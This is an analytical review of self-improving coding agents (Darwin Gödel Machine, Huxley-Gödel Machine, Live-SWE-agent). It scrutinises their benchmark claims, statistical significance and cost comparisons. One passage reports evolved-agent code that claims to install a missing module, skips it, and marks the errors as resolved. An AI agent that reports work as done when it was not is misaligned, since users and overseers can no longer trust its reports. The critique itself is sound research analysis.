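Zhang and colleagues dropped the second try for both agents, reasoning that an agent in real use doesn't see the results of hidden tests. That reasoning holds when someone wants a new feature and has no tests for it yet. But when code fails in practice, somebody usually reports the error and asks for a fix, and Aider is designed for that kind of exchange.

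The one-try rule applied to both agents but disadvantaged Aider more. In the benchmark, Aider's model sees the results of running its code only when it gets a second try. The evolved agent can run code in a shell at any time, and its scaffold can restart the task twice after failed tests. The rule limits it to one submission, but it may make three full attempts before submitting. The search had in effect replaced the feedback that Aider lost, using the agent's own tests instead of the hidden ones.

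Zhang and colleagues show Aider's score only as a dotted line on a chart, so the size of its loss is hard to state exactly. According to their text, Aider scored higher than the starting agent's 14.0% and well below the evolved agent's 38.0% on the same 50 tasks. They also don't name the model Aider used, though it was presumably o3-mini.

Aider's published two-try scores are far higher. In February 2025, Willison's *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet* listed 60.4% for both o3-mini at its high reasoning setting and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking. Wizwand's *Code Editing on Aider-Polyglot* gives 45.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Wizwand doesn't state the number of tries, but this is probably also a two-try score, because its figure for OpenAI's o1 matches the leaderboard's two-try score.

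| Base model | Starting agent, one try | Evolved agent, one try | Aider, two tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% | 60.4% (high reasoning setting) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% | 45.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 60.4% (no extended thinking) |

Only Aider had feedback from the hidden tests, so the last column doesn't show that Aider is the better agent, but it does give a rough idea of how much that feedback helps. With o3-mini, Aider scored below 38% on one try and 60.4% on two, a gain of more than 22 points. Whatever Aider's exact one-try score was, this gain is larger than the evolved agent's lead over it, because 60.4% is above the evolved agent's 38.0%.

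Some of that difference may come from the reasoning setting, which Zhang and colleagues don't list for o3-mini. On Aider's leaderboard, the setting usually changes scores by less than this. Steel.dev's *Aider*, a June 2026 copy of the leaderboard, shows GPT-5 at 81.3% on its low setting and 88.0% on its high one. The 50 tasks may also have been harder for Aider than the full 225. Still, the second try probably accounts for most of the gap. It had a large effect on Aider's older benchmark too, where Claude 3 Opus solved about 54% of the tasks on one try and 68.4% on two, according to Aider.

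The one-try result is also less certain than "far surpasses" implies. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, the lead is statistically significant at the 5% level only if Aider solved 10 or fewer of the 50 tasks, compared with the evolved agent's 19. A paired test might need a smaller gap, but it would require the result for each task. The evolved agent's score also fell from 38.0% on the 50 tasks to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Aider did not go through the same selection, so there is no reason to expect a similar drop in its score, and its true deficit is probably several points smaller than the chart shows.

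With o3-mini, the evolved agent probably beats Aider on one try, though the margin is uncertain. Nobody knows which would win if both had a second try. The evolved agent might gain less than Aider from the hidden tests, because it has already caught some of its mistakes with its own tests, or it might gain more, because it can investigate a failure in the shell. At these prices, a full run of either agent costs about $20, so the comparison would be cheap to make.

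### Steps, tokens and money

Aider usually needs one or two substantial replies from the base model per task. The evolved agent calls the model at every step and resends the conversation so far. A 20-step task can therefore use many times the tokens of a single answer, and the evolved agent may go through this process three times.

The published costs differ less than this would suggest. The estimate of $5 for 60 tasks comes to about 8 cents a task. The leaderboard run of Aider with o3-mini cost $18.16 for 225 tasks, which is also about 8 cents a task.

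But the two figures measure different things. The $5 is a general estimate for testing an agent, and better agents usually cost more to run. Aider's figure includes the second try and o3-mini's high reasoning setting, which makes each reply longer. On one try, at the same setting, Aider would have cost perhaps 5 cents a task. The evolved agent probably cost more to run than Aider in the comparison, but the difference can't be calculated without token counts for both.

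Spending more on Aider might not have closed the gap. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a large allowance for extended thinking roughly doubled the cost of the leaderboard run, from $17.72 to $36.83, and raised the score by 4.5 points. The gain from a second try with o3-mini looks several times larger. With only one try, Aider mainly lacked information about whether its code worked, and the evolved agent could get some of that by running its own tests.

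### The evolved agent on Claude

Zhang and colleagues also ran the evolved agent on two Claude models, without further search. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the evolved agent scored 33.3% on the full benchmark and the starting agent scored 32.0%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 36.8% and 35.6%. Each gain is about three tasks out of 225, compared with 37 tasks for o3-mini.

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper concludes that the improvements generalize across models. The SWE-bench results support that, but the Polyglot results do not. Even if the evolved agent had solved three extra tasks and lost none, that would be weak evidence, because three fair coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. Treated as separate samples, the scores on each Claude model are compatible with anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 10. That range excludes a gain as large as o3-mini's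 16 points.

A likely explanation is that the starting agent was a poor fit for o3-mini, and the search fixed this. In the starting agent, o3-mini solved less than half as many tasks as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Aider, o3-mini did better than Claude, 60.4% to 45.3%, although its high reasoning setting may have helped. In the evolved agent, the two models score nearly the same. Changes that help o3-mini recover from its mistakes would close the gap if Claude already tested and corrected its code without being told to.

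Zhang and colleagues have published the starting agent's Polyglot logs, so anyone could confirm this by checking whether o3-mini tended to stop without testing its code or had trouble with the tools. For the Polyglot search, the researchers added detailed warnings to o1's prompt about the format of tool definitions, including a list of arguments that are not permitted. Presumably some agents had failed because o3-mini's interface rejected their tools.

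The small gain on Claude 3.5 Sonnet also weakens the assumption that an agent that improves on the benchmark also improves at modifying itself. In this search, agents used o3-mini to solve exercises but Claude 3.5 Sonnet to modify themselves. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the final agent was hardly better at Polyglot than the starting agent.

The agent may still have become better at editing its own code. Finer editing commands should help more with an agent's long source files than with short exercises, and the control with a fixed editor did score lower. But the benchmark scores that guided the search were measured with o3-mini, so a rising score was not direct evidence that the agent was getting better at editing its code with Claude.

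### Other benchmarks and languages

The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot and solved only four fewer tasks than the agent evolved on Polyglot, even though the SWE-bench search had used Claude. Both searches had added finer editing commands and repeated attempts guided by test results. These features seem to help o3-mini whichever search added them, so most of the gain on Polyglot can't come from fitting the agent to Polyglot's exercises.

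The gain was smaller in the other direction, where the agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from the starting agent's 20.0%. That starting score matches the earlier one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so this test presumably used Claude as well. If so, the agent evolved on Polyglot has been tested on Claude models three times, and no gain was much larger than one standard error.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the search using only Polyglot's Python tasks and tested the resulting agent on the other five languages. It did slightly better on Python than the agent from the main search and worse on the other languages, but on those languages it still clearly beat both the starting agent and Aider. This is good evidence that the improvements don't depend on one programming language.

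It is weaker evidence that they extend to new problems, because Polyglot often repeats an exercise in several languages. In the main search, the 50 tasks cover only 38 exercises. One exercise, picking the best of several poker hands, appears in Python and Rust, and another, called "wordy", appears in four languages. An agent selected on the Python version of an exercise may therefore face the same problem in a language that counts as unseen. The repeats also make the 50-task scores less precise than the standard errors above suggest, since an agent that understands an exercise in one language is more likely to solve it in another.

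## The Huxley-Gödel Machine against SWE-agent with GPT-5 mini

The Huxley-Gödel Machine is a self-improvement system from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology. It differs from the Darwin Gödel Machine mainly in how it chooses which agents to modify and test. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) compared the best agent from their largest run with SWE-agent on SWE-bench Lite, using GPT-5 mini as the base model for both. The evolved agent solved 49.0% of the 300 tasks and SWE-agent solved 47.6%, a gap of about four tasks. On the 207 tasks that the search had never used, the gap was one task.

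### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents at random, favoring agents with high benchmark scores. Wang and colleagues argue that a high score is a poor guide for choosing the next parent, because a mediocre agent may have stronger descendants than one that solves many tasks. They therefore judge an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is named after Julian Huxley, a biologist who wrote about clades, and the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help.

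What they would like to know about each agent is its clade-metaproductivity, or CMP. This is the score they should expect from the best agent in its clade when the search ends. Since nobody can know this in advance, they estimate it from the results so far:

estimated CMP = S / (S + F)

S is the total number of tasks that the agent and all its descendants have solved, and F is the total they have failed. Suppose an agent has solved 4 of 10 tasks, one of its children 5 of 10, and another 15 of 20. The agent's own success rate is 40%, but its clade has solved 24 of 40, so the agent's estimate is 60%.

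The estimate averages over the clade, while CMP measures the clade's best member. Wang and colleagues narrow this difference by testing strong agents more often, which gives those agents more weight in the average.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* also proves that a search that knew every agent's true CMP could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. In the paper's simplified setting, a Gödel machine repeatedly chooses between a parent and its child, and an agent's CMP is exactly the expected final score from choosing it. The proof assumes that only editing uses up the budget, and it doesn't show that the pooled success rate is a good estimate of the true CMP.

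The evidence for that comes from finished searches. Wang and colleagues correlated the estimate for each agent with the best score among its descendants, after removing results that would have counted toward both. They did the same for the Darwin Gödel Machine and for SICA, an earlier system that always modifies the best agent so far. Both rely on an agent's own score.

On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.78 for the pooled estimate, 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. These figures give more weight to estimates based on more tests. With equal weights, the correlations are 0.51, 0.44 and 0.41, so the pooled estimate's advantage is much smaller. On Polyglot, the pooled estimate did clearly better with either weighting.

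### Choosing what to edit and what to test

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, every new agent immediately attempts a batch of tasks. An agent that fails its first nine tasks still gets a tenth, even if an older and more promising agent has hardly been tried. The Huxley-Gödel Machine separates the two activities. At each step, the control program either creates one new agent or runs one existing agent on one task:

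1. It compares the number of agents in the archive with N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. If the archive is no larger than that, it creates an agent. Otherwise it runs a test.
2. To create an agent, it draws a random number for every agent in the archive, based on the successes and failures of the agent's clade. The agent with the highest number modifies itself.
3. To run a test, it makes similar draws based on each agent's own successes and failures. The winner attempts one task it has not yet tried.

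Drawing numbers this way is a standard technique called Thompson sampling. Each number comes from a beta distribution, a curve over possible success rates that peaks near the observed rate and gets narrower as results accumulate. An agent with few results has a wide curve, so it sometimes gets a high number and is selected, which rarely happens to an agent with many failures.

The two parameters of the curve are τ(1 + successes) and τ(1 + failures), where τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. τ is 1 at the start, 2 at the halfway point and 10 when a tenth of the budget remains. A larger τ narrows all the curves, so the search explores widely at first and later concentrates on the most promising candidates.

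The rule in the first step allows about 55 agents after 800 tests and 220 after 8,000, an average of only about 15 and 36 tests per agent. With so few tests, an agent can easily score well by luck. Running many steps in parallel makes this worse because easy tasks finish first. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten tasks, after which their success rates fell quickly.

The program guards against lucky starts when it chooses the final agent. It estimates a cautious lower limit for each agent's success rate, apparently the 1st percentile of its curve, and returns the agent with the highest limit. An agent that has solved 34 of 60 tasks has a limit of about 42% and would beat one that has solved 6 of 10, which has a higher raw score but a limit of about 26%. Selection bias still remains among agents that have all attempted many of the same tasks.

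### Three searches from the same starting agent

Wang and colleagues first compared the Huxley-Gödel Machine with the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA. All three searches began with the same agent, a slightly modified version of the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent, and each was limited to 800 tests. In every search, GPT-5, the stronger model, edited the agents' code and GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. The searches used the 60 tasks that every working agent had attempted in the Darwin Gödel Machine's own SWE-bench run, all from Django and Sphinx.

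| Search | Tasks solved out of 60 | Resolve rate | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 24 | 40.0% | – |
| SICA | 30 | 50.0% | broke down |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 32 | 53.3% | 1,231 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 34 | 56.7% | 517 |

SICA's run failed after 360 tests because its prompts repeatedly exceeded the model's maximum length, possibly because SICA gives the agent the whole search history when it modifies itself. Its 50.0% score comes from less than half the budget and is hard to compare with the 17% to 53% that *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists as SICA's original result on a different set of tasks.

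The comparison between the other two is unusually well controlled, but their scores differ by only two tasks. That gap is about 0.4 standard errors if the scores are treated as separate samples, and it would not be significant even in a paired test. Each score also comes from a single search.

On Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 30.5%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 27.1%, SICA 25.4% and the starting agent 20.3%. These searches used two open-weight Qwen models, a large one for editing and a small one for solving. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 59, but not out of the full 225, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine was probably two tasks here as well.

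The saving in computer time is much clearer. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half as many CPU-hours as the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench and about a seventh as many on Polyglot, for the same number of tests. Wang and colleagues attribute this to running steps in parallel, with the processor starting a new step as soon as one finishes. However, CPU-hours measure how long the computers were reserved and are a poor guide to the cost of the models.

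Both findings held up in a rerun with newer models. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) ran the Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine three times each on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash both editing the agents and solving the tasks. Five of the eight authors also worked on the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Both searches started at 60.0%. The Huxley runs reached 86.7%, 88.3% and 90.0%, and the Darwin runs reached 85.0%, 86.7% and 88.3%. The averages differ by one task, about 1.2 standard errors given the variation between runs. In single runs with Qwen-3.7-Plus, the Darwin Gödel Machine was ahead by one task. With DeepSeek, the Huxley-Gödel Machine again needed far less time, about 16 hours instead of 43, and cost about $30 instead of $45.

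Which of these agents the search picks as parents may not matter much if a single edit can produce most of the gain. Ren and colleagues also built a system that has the model read several edited versions and combine their best ideas, without running the new agents on benchmark tasks during the search. It averaged 85.6%. In one run, six of the first seven edited copies of the starting agent already scored between 76.7% and 83.3%.

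The rerun also shows that scores on the search tasks can be poor predictors of performance elsewhere. With DeepSeek, the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 28.3 points on the search tasks, but only 1.3 on a sample of SWE-bench Verified and 0.7 on a sample of Polyglot. With Qwen, it gained 15.0 points on the search tasks, 6.0 on the SWE-bench Verified sample and 8.0 on the Polyglot sample.

None of these experiments included a hand-built agent. Xia and colleagues report that Live-SWE-agent, which builds tools while it works on a task and needs no search beforehand, later scored 65.0% on the 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

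### 8,000 tests on all of SWE-bench Verified

For the comparison with human designs, Wang and colleagues ran a much larger search, with 8,000 tests across all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They removed the starting agent's file-editing tool, leaving only the bash shell, so the search would start with fewer human design choices. They also raised the time limits for solving a task and for modifying an agent from one hour to five. The starting agent solved 53.2% of the tasks with GPT-5 mini, and the best evolved agent solved 61.4%. The paper names only GPT-5 mini for this run, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 made the edits, as it had in the smaller search.

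Wang and colleagues write that the evolved agent beat the best human-designed agent using GPT-5 mini on the Verified leaderboard. Mini-SWE-agent, the natural comparison, scored 59.8% with this model.

| Agent on GPT-5 mini | Tasks solved out of 500 | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 266 | 53.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 299 | 59.8% |
| Evolved agent | 307 | 61.4% |

The evolved agent solved eight more tasks than mini-SWE-agent, a gap of half a standard error if the scores are treated as independent samples. A paired test would be significant only if the two agents' results differed on at most about 16 of the 500 tasks, which is very unlikely given the usual noise between runs.

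The evolved agent was also selected by its score on these same 500 tasks, while mini-SWE-agent was not. If ten finalists were equally good and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score would be about 1.5 points too high on average, which is almost the whole lead. The designers of mini-SWE-agent could watch the benchmark too, but SWE-bench's maintainers say they don't tune mini-SWE-agent's leaderboard setup for higher scores. The lack of tuning also makes it a fairly weak baseline, so beating it by a small margin doesn't show that the evolved agent would beat a scaffold that people had optimized for GPT-5 mini.

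Mini-SWE-agent solved 33 more tasks than the starting agent, even though both have bash as their only tool, so most of the 61.4% agent's 41-task gain only brings it level with mini-SWE-agent. The difference between mini-SWE-agent and the starting agent may lie in the prompt, in how the scaffold handles output, or in when it lets the model stop. Wang and colleagues don't describe the 61.4% agent's scaffold, so it is unclear whether the search found the improvements mini-SWE-agent already has or different ones.

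The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper prints code from other evolved agents, which shows that useless changes can survive. One agent gained a function that is supposed to repair errors after a failed test run. When a Python module is missing, the function only writes that it "would attempt to install" the module and, according to a comment in the code, skips the installation. It then returns a value that marks the errors as resolved. A search guided only by test scores doesn't specifically select against code like this if it does little harm.

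### SWE-agent on the same model

SWE-bench Lite is a better test because most of its tasks played no part in the search. Of its 300 tasks, 207 are not in Verified. Wang and colleagues ran the 61.4% agent on the full set with GPT-5 mini and reported its scores on all 300 tasks and on the 207 new ones.

For the human side, they chose SWE-agent, which then held first place on the Lite leaderboard among entries that SWE-bench had checked. That entry used Claude 4 Sonnet, and no checked entry used GPT-5 mini. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, explain that they ran the same version of SWE-agent themselves, with the same configuration, and replaced only the model. The percentages correspond to these numbers of solved tasks:

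| Agent on GPT-5 mini | All 300 tasks | 93 tasks also in Verified | 207 new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 132 (44.0%) | 60 | 72 (34.8%) |
| SWE-agent | 143 (47.6%) | 61 | 82 (39.6%) |
| Evolved agent | 147 (49.0%) | 64 | 83 (40.1%) |

The evolved agent solved four more tasks than SWE-agent, and tasks it had been selected on account for three of the four. A four-task lead would be weak evidence even in the best case for the evolved agent, where it solved every task that SWE-agent did.

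On the 207 new tasks the agents are practically tied. If the scores are treated as independent samples, the 95% range for the true difference runs from the evolved agent being about 9 points worse to about 10 points better. If the agents' results differed on 40 of the tasks, a paired analysis would narrow this to about 6 points either way. Wang and colleagues conclude that the evolved agent outperforms SWE-agent and that the improvement comes from its design, but the scores support only the weaker claim that it is roughly as good.

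The configuration may also have slightly favored the evolved agent. The search had selected it for its results with GPT-5 mini, while SWE-agent ran with settings from an entry that used Claude. Anyone seeking SWE-agent's best score with GPT-5 mini would probably have adjusted its prompts or limits first.

The gain over the starting agent is larger. The evolved agent solved 15 more tasks, including 11 more of the new ones. It gained 5.3 points on the new tasks and 4.3 points on the 93 used in the search, so there is no sign that it had learned tricks for particular tasks. Both gains are smaller than its 8.2-point gain on Verified. Selection bias could explain the difference, but there are too few tasks to be sure.

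Even the 11-task gain is about 1.1 standard errors if the scores are treated as independent samples. It would be significant in a paired test if the agents' results differed on at most about 31 of the 207 tasks, which is possible because the agents share a model and one descends from the other. The new tasks also come from the same group of 12 Python projects as those in Verified, so an agent that had adapted to Django's layout would keep that advantage.

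Compared with the starting agent, SWE-agent solved 10 more of the new tasks and the evolved agent solved 11 more. The Lite results suggest that an automatic search brought a bare agent with a shell to about the level of a well-known hand-built one. That would be useful if the search is cheap. In a note that mentions all three search methods, Wang and colleagues put their spending at about $5,000, but it is unclear whether this includes the large run.

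### What "matched budgets" covers

Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that the evolved agent beat SWE-agent "under matched budgets", but they never define the phrase. Their appendix gives the five-hour time limit for the large search, but no limit on money, tokens or steps for either agent in the Lite comparison. They kept SWE-agent's configuration from the Claude entry, so it presumably ran under that entry's limits. They don't say whether the evolved agent had the same limits.

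A spending cap may not have made much difference. According to Xia and colleagues, mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5 mini costs an average of 4 cents per task on SWE-bench Verified, far below its $3 cap. If SWE-agent's costs are similar, it would rarely have reached the cap.

But two agents with the same cap can spend very different amounts. The paper doesn't report either agent's cost per task or how many attempts the evolved agent makes before it submits. The printed code from another evolved agent, apparently from the Polyglot search, allows up to three. If the agent in the Lite comparison also tries several times, it might have cost several times as much per task as SWE-agent to tie with it. The phrase can't include the search budget either, because SWE-agent had nothing comparable to the 8,000 tests.

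### The "human-level" claim

The phrase "human-level coding agent development" in the paper's title means that the search is supposed to produce an agent as good as the best ones people have built. It doesn't mean that the agent programs as well as a person.

The evidence for this claim comes from a separate comparison, in which the agents used different models. Wang and colleagues ran the evolved agent on Lite with GPT-5 and compared its score with SWE-agent's leaderboard score with Claude 4 Sonnet. The evolved agent solved 57.3% of the 300 tasks and SWE-agent solved 56.7%, a gap of two tasks. On the 207 new tasks, the scores were 48.8% and 48.3%, a gap of one task.

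The evolved agent with GPT-5 reached the top of that leaderboard's checked entries as of September 2025, but these scores can't show how much of this was due to the scaffold. Moving from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5 gained the evolved agent 25 tasks, about six times its lead over SWE-agent with GPT-5 mini. Wang and colleagues don't report scores for SWE-agent or the starting agent with GPT-5, so it's also unclear whether the search's improvements help GPT-5 at all, although the paper says they transfer to it.

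The October 2025 preprint gives slightly lower scores for the same combination, 57% overall and 47.8% on the new tasks. In the preprint, the evolved agent solved one fewer new task than SWE-agent, while in the later version it solved one more. Rerunning the agent can reverse a difference that small.

Press coverage applied the claim to a different benchmark. The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision* put "human-level performance" in a heading about SWE-bench Verified, which the search had used to select the agent.

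The 2026 version of the paper adds a test on SWE-bench-Live, whose tasks come from bug reports filed since 2024 in 93 repositories. Newer tasks are less likely to be in a model's training data, and most of the repositories are not among the 12 in the original SWE-bench. On the benchmark's Lite subset, the evolved agent solved 27.0% of tasks with GPT-5.1 Codex mini, compared with 24.7% for the previous leader. Both percentages are consistent with a subset of 300 tasks, which would make the gap seven tasks, or about 0.6 standard errors.

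Wang and colleagues don't name the agent or the model behind the 24.7%. GPT-5.1 Codex mini is also newer than the model used in the search, so the lead could come from the model, the scaffold or both. Running SWE-agent or mini-SWE-agent on the same subset with GPT-5.1 Codex mini would have given a same-model comparison on tasks that neither scaffold's designers had used.

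## Agents that change themselves while solving a task

The evolved agents described so far had all stopped changing before their final test. In Live-SWE-agent and SPELL, the base model writes part of its own scaffold while it works on a task, then starts from scratch on the next one. Neither system searches for an agent beforehand, so there is no search budget to count, and nobody picks the best of many versions by benchmark score. On SWE-bench Verified, Live-SWE-agent scored 3 to 5 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with each of four models. SPELL roughly tied with mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Lite and did worse on a set of command-line tasks.

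### How Live-SWE-agent works

Live-SWE-agent consists of mini-SWE-agent, a 100-line agent whose only tool is a bash shell, and two added pieces of text. Xia and colleagues distribute it as a configuration file for mini-SWE-agent.

The first addition is to the opening prompt, where Xia and colleagues tell the model that it can write its own tools as Python scripts and give it a template. The tools can serve any purpose and need not be useful beyond the current task, but the model should write at least a simple editing tool.

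The second addition is a reminder to the model to look back over its work and "decide if there are any tools you can create". The scaffold attaches it only to command outputs shorter than 10,000 characters. For longer outputs, the scaffold shows the model the beginning and the end, plus a warning and a suggestion to use a narrower command or a tool for viewing fewer lines.

Otherwise a task runs as it does in mini-SWE-agent. The model creates a tool by issuing a command that saves a script to a file, and later commands run the script. In one test on 50 tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote an average of 3.3 tools per task.

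One of the printed examples is an editing tool that can replace, insert or delete text in a file. In outline, the replace operation works like this:

```python
if old_text in lines:
    ...  # put new_text in its place
else:
    print(f"Warning: '{old_text}' not found in {line_range}")
```

The warning is useful because sed, the standard shell command for such edits, reports success even when it finds nothing to replace, so the model may believe it has fixed a bug when the file hasn't changed. Another tool searches the code, skipping hidden folders, and shows the lines around each match, stopping after 20 matches. SWE-agent's hand-written search command is very similar.

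Other tools fit only one task. While working on a bug in Open Library, a book catalog, the model wrote a script that displays library records stored in a binary format called MARC. Xia and colleagues use this example to explain why the model doesn't write all its tools at the start. The need to read MARC files becomes clear only after the model has looked into the bug.

### Four models on SWE-bench Verified

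Live-SWE-agent kept mini-SWE-agent's default limits on steps and spending, and submitted one patch per task.

| Base model | mini-SWE-agent | Cost per task | Live-SWE-agent | Cost per task | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | $0.04 | 63.0% | $0.05 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | $0.28 | 68.4% | $0.27 | 17 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | $0.56 | 75.4% | $0.68 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | $0.46 | 77.4% | $0.48 | 16 |

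Chance could explain the gain on any one model. If the two scores were independent samples, the gap would be 1.7 standard errors for Claude and between 1.0 and 1.2 for the other three models. The four results together are stronger evidence, because Live-SWE-agent solved 73 more tasks in 2,000 attempts, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors on the same assumption.

A paired test would probably give a clearer result because the two agents share nearly all of their scaffold. For Claude, the gain would be significant if the agents' results differed on at most about 150 of the 500 tasks. For the other models, the limit is between 65 and 75 tasks. Xia and colleagues have published Live-SWE-agent's complete runs, so the test should be possible.

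The main weakness of the comparison is that Xia and colleagues ran only their own agent. They took mini-SWE-agent's scores from earlier published results, as they did for SWE-agent and the three offline systems discussed below. The two sets of runs may therefore have used different versions of mini-SWE-agent or different settings. For example, Xia and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 1 for OpenAI's models. They believe mini-SWE-agent's runs used the same value, but they aren't certain.

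Such differences can matter for a gain of this size. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a collection of published scores, lists mini-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 68.4%, 2.2 points below its score in the comparison. The settings behind that figure may differ too, but it shows that the baseline could change by half the size of the gain. Rerunning mini-SWE-agent on all four models would have cost about $670, based on the costs in the table.

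The gain may also be smaller on stronger models. Xia and colleagues later reported 79.2% for Live-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.5, and Wizwand lists 77.8% for mini-SWE-agent. The two runs, by different groups, differ by seven tasks.

### Why 14 points became 5

Xia and colleagues tested the parts of their design on 50 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

| Version | Tasks solved out of 50 | Resolve rate | Tools per task |
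|---|---|---|---|
| No tool writing (mini-SWE-agent) | 31 | 62.0% | 0 |
| Tool instructions, no reminders | 32 | 64.0% | 2.92 |
| Tool instructions and reminders | 38 | 76.0% | 3.28 |

The full version of Live-SWE-agent gained 14 points over mini-SWE-agent on these 50 tasks, but only 4.8 on all 500. Live-SWE-agent scored about the same on both sets (76.0% and 75.4%), while mini-SWE-agent scored 62.0% on the 50 tasks and 70.6% on all 500. Almost all of the discrepancy therefore comes from mini-SWE-agent's low score on the sample. It solved 31 of the 50 tasks, when its overall rate would predict about 35, and a difference of that size is well within the range of chance. If the 50-task scores come from the same runs as the full scores, the gain on the other 450 tasks was 3.8 points.

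Samples of this size can reverse a result. With GPT-5 mini, Live-SWE-agent solved one fewer task than mini-SWE-agent on the 50 tasks, but 16 more on the full set. Scores can also vary widely from run to run. On Princeton HAL's own 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, two runs of the same agent with Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% and 68%.

This makes it hard to say what the reminders contribute. Taken at face value, the tool instructions alone added one solved task and the reminders added another six, although the reminders barely increased the number of tools. Xia and colleagues suggest that the reminders lead the model to write tools that fit the problem better. Pausing to review its work might also help the model whether or not it writes a tool. Testing a version with reminders to reflect but no mention of tools, preferably on all 500 tasks, would have separated these explanations.

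One result on the 50 tasks is too large to be noise. The score of GPT-5 Nano, a small, cheap model, fell from 44% to 14%, or from 22 tasks to 7. Xia and colleagues read the logs and found that the model didn't understand the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop.

They also conclude that stronger models benefit more. GPT-5 Nano, the weakest model, did benefit less than the others, but the full benchmark shows no such trend among the other four. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest scores but gained no more than GPT-5 mini.

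### Tools from the model, instructions from people

Mini-SWE-agent's shell already lets the model write and run any script. Live-SWE-agent adds only human-written text that encourages the model to do so. In that sense, the comparison measures the effect of a better prompt.

People also made some of the design decisions that the term "self-evolving" might seem to credit to the model. SWE-agent's designers found in 2024 that an editing command raised scores considerably, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's search improved its editing tool early on. Xia and colleagues instruct the model to write an editing tool. The model writes the code and decides on its own to build tools like the MARC viewer. But it never changes the prompt, the reminder or the loop that calls it, and its tools disappear when the task ends.

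Measuring what the model gains by writing its own tools would require comparing Live-SWE-agent with a version of mini-SWE-agent that has good editing and search tools written in advance. Xia and colleagues argue that a fixed set of tools would do worse, because different projects need different tools and too many can confuse the model. They support this by showing that the tools the model writes vary by project and programming language, which shows that the model adapts its tools but not that adapting them solves more tasks.

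Comparing Live-SWE-agent with SWE-agent, which comes with hand-written tools, is the closest thing to that test. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, Wizwand lists SWE-agent at 76.0%, Live-SWE-agent at 75.4% and OpenHands at 74.6%. The runs may have had different limits, and the scaffolds differ in more than their tools. Still, the scores provide no evidence that tools written during the task work better than tools people wrote beforehand.

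Live-SWE-agent has the practical advantage of needing much less code. It gets a similar score to SWE-agent with about 100 lines and a longer prompt, while SWE-agent has close to 7,000 lines. The model has to write tools that developers would otherwise have written, and it does so again on every task. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this added 12 cents per task.

### Live-SWE-agent against the offline searches

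Xia and colleagues also compared Live-SWE-agent with SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine on the 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks from the Huxley-Gödel Machine's experiments. All the final agents ran on GPT-5 mini. Live-SWE-agent solved 39 tasks (65.0%), and the best of the other three solved 34 (56.7%).

Live-SWE-agent's five-task lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent is too small to be significant in an exact paired test, even if Live-SWE-agent solved every task that the other agent did. But unlike Live-SWE-agent, the offline systems used these 60 tasks to choose their agents, so selection bias probably makes Live-SWE-agent's lead look smaller than it is.

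The starting points differ much more than the final scores. The offline searches began with an agent that solved 24 of the 60 tasks, and Live-SWE-agent began with mini-SWE-agent. Xia and colleagues don't report mini-SWE-agent's score on these tasks, but it solved 59.8% of the full benchmark with this model. The 60 tasks don't seem unusually easy or hard, since Live-SWE-agent scored 65.0% on them and 63.0% overall. So mini-SWE-agent would probably solve 36 of them, give or take a few, which is already more than any of the three evolved agents solved.

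If so, the agent that people built accounts for about two of the five tasks in Live-SWE-agent's lead, and the tools that Live-SWE-agent writes account for about three. The searches gained more, 6 to 10 tasks, but from a much weaker start. Xia and colleagues list zero offline hours for Live-SWE-agent, which leaves out the work people did to develop mini-SWE-agent and the added prompt.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the Confucius Code Agent

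On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and SWE-agent solved 43.6%. Xia and colleagues present this as evidence that an agent can do better by writing its own tools than by starting with hand-made ones. But the gap is only about 16 tasks, or 0.8 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent samples.

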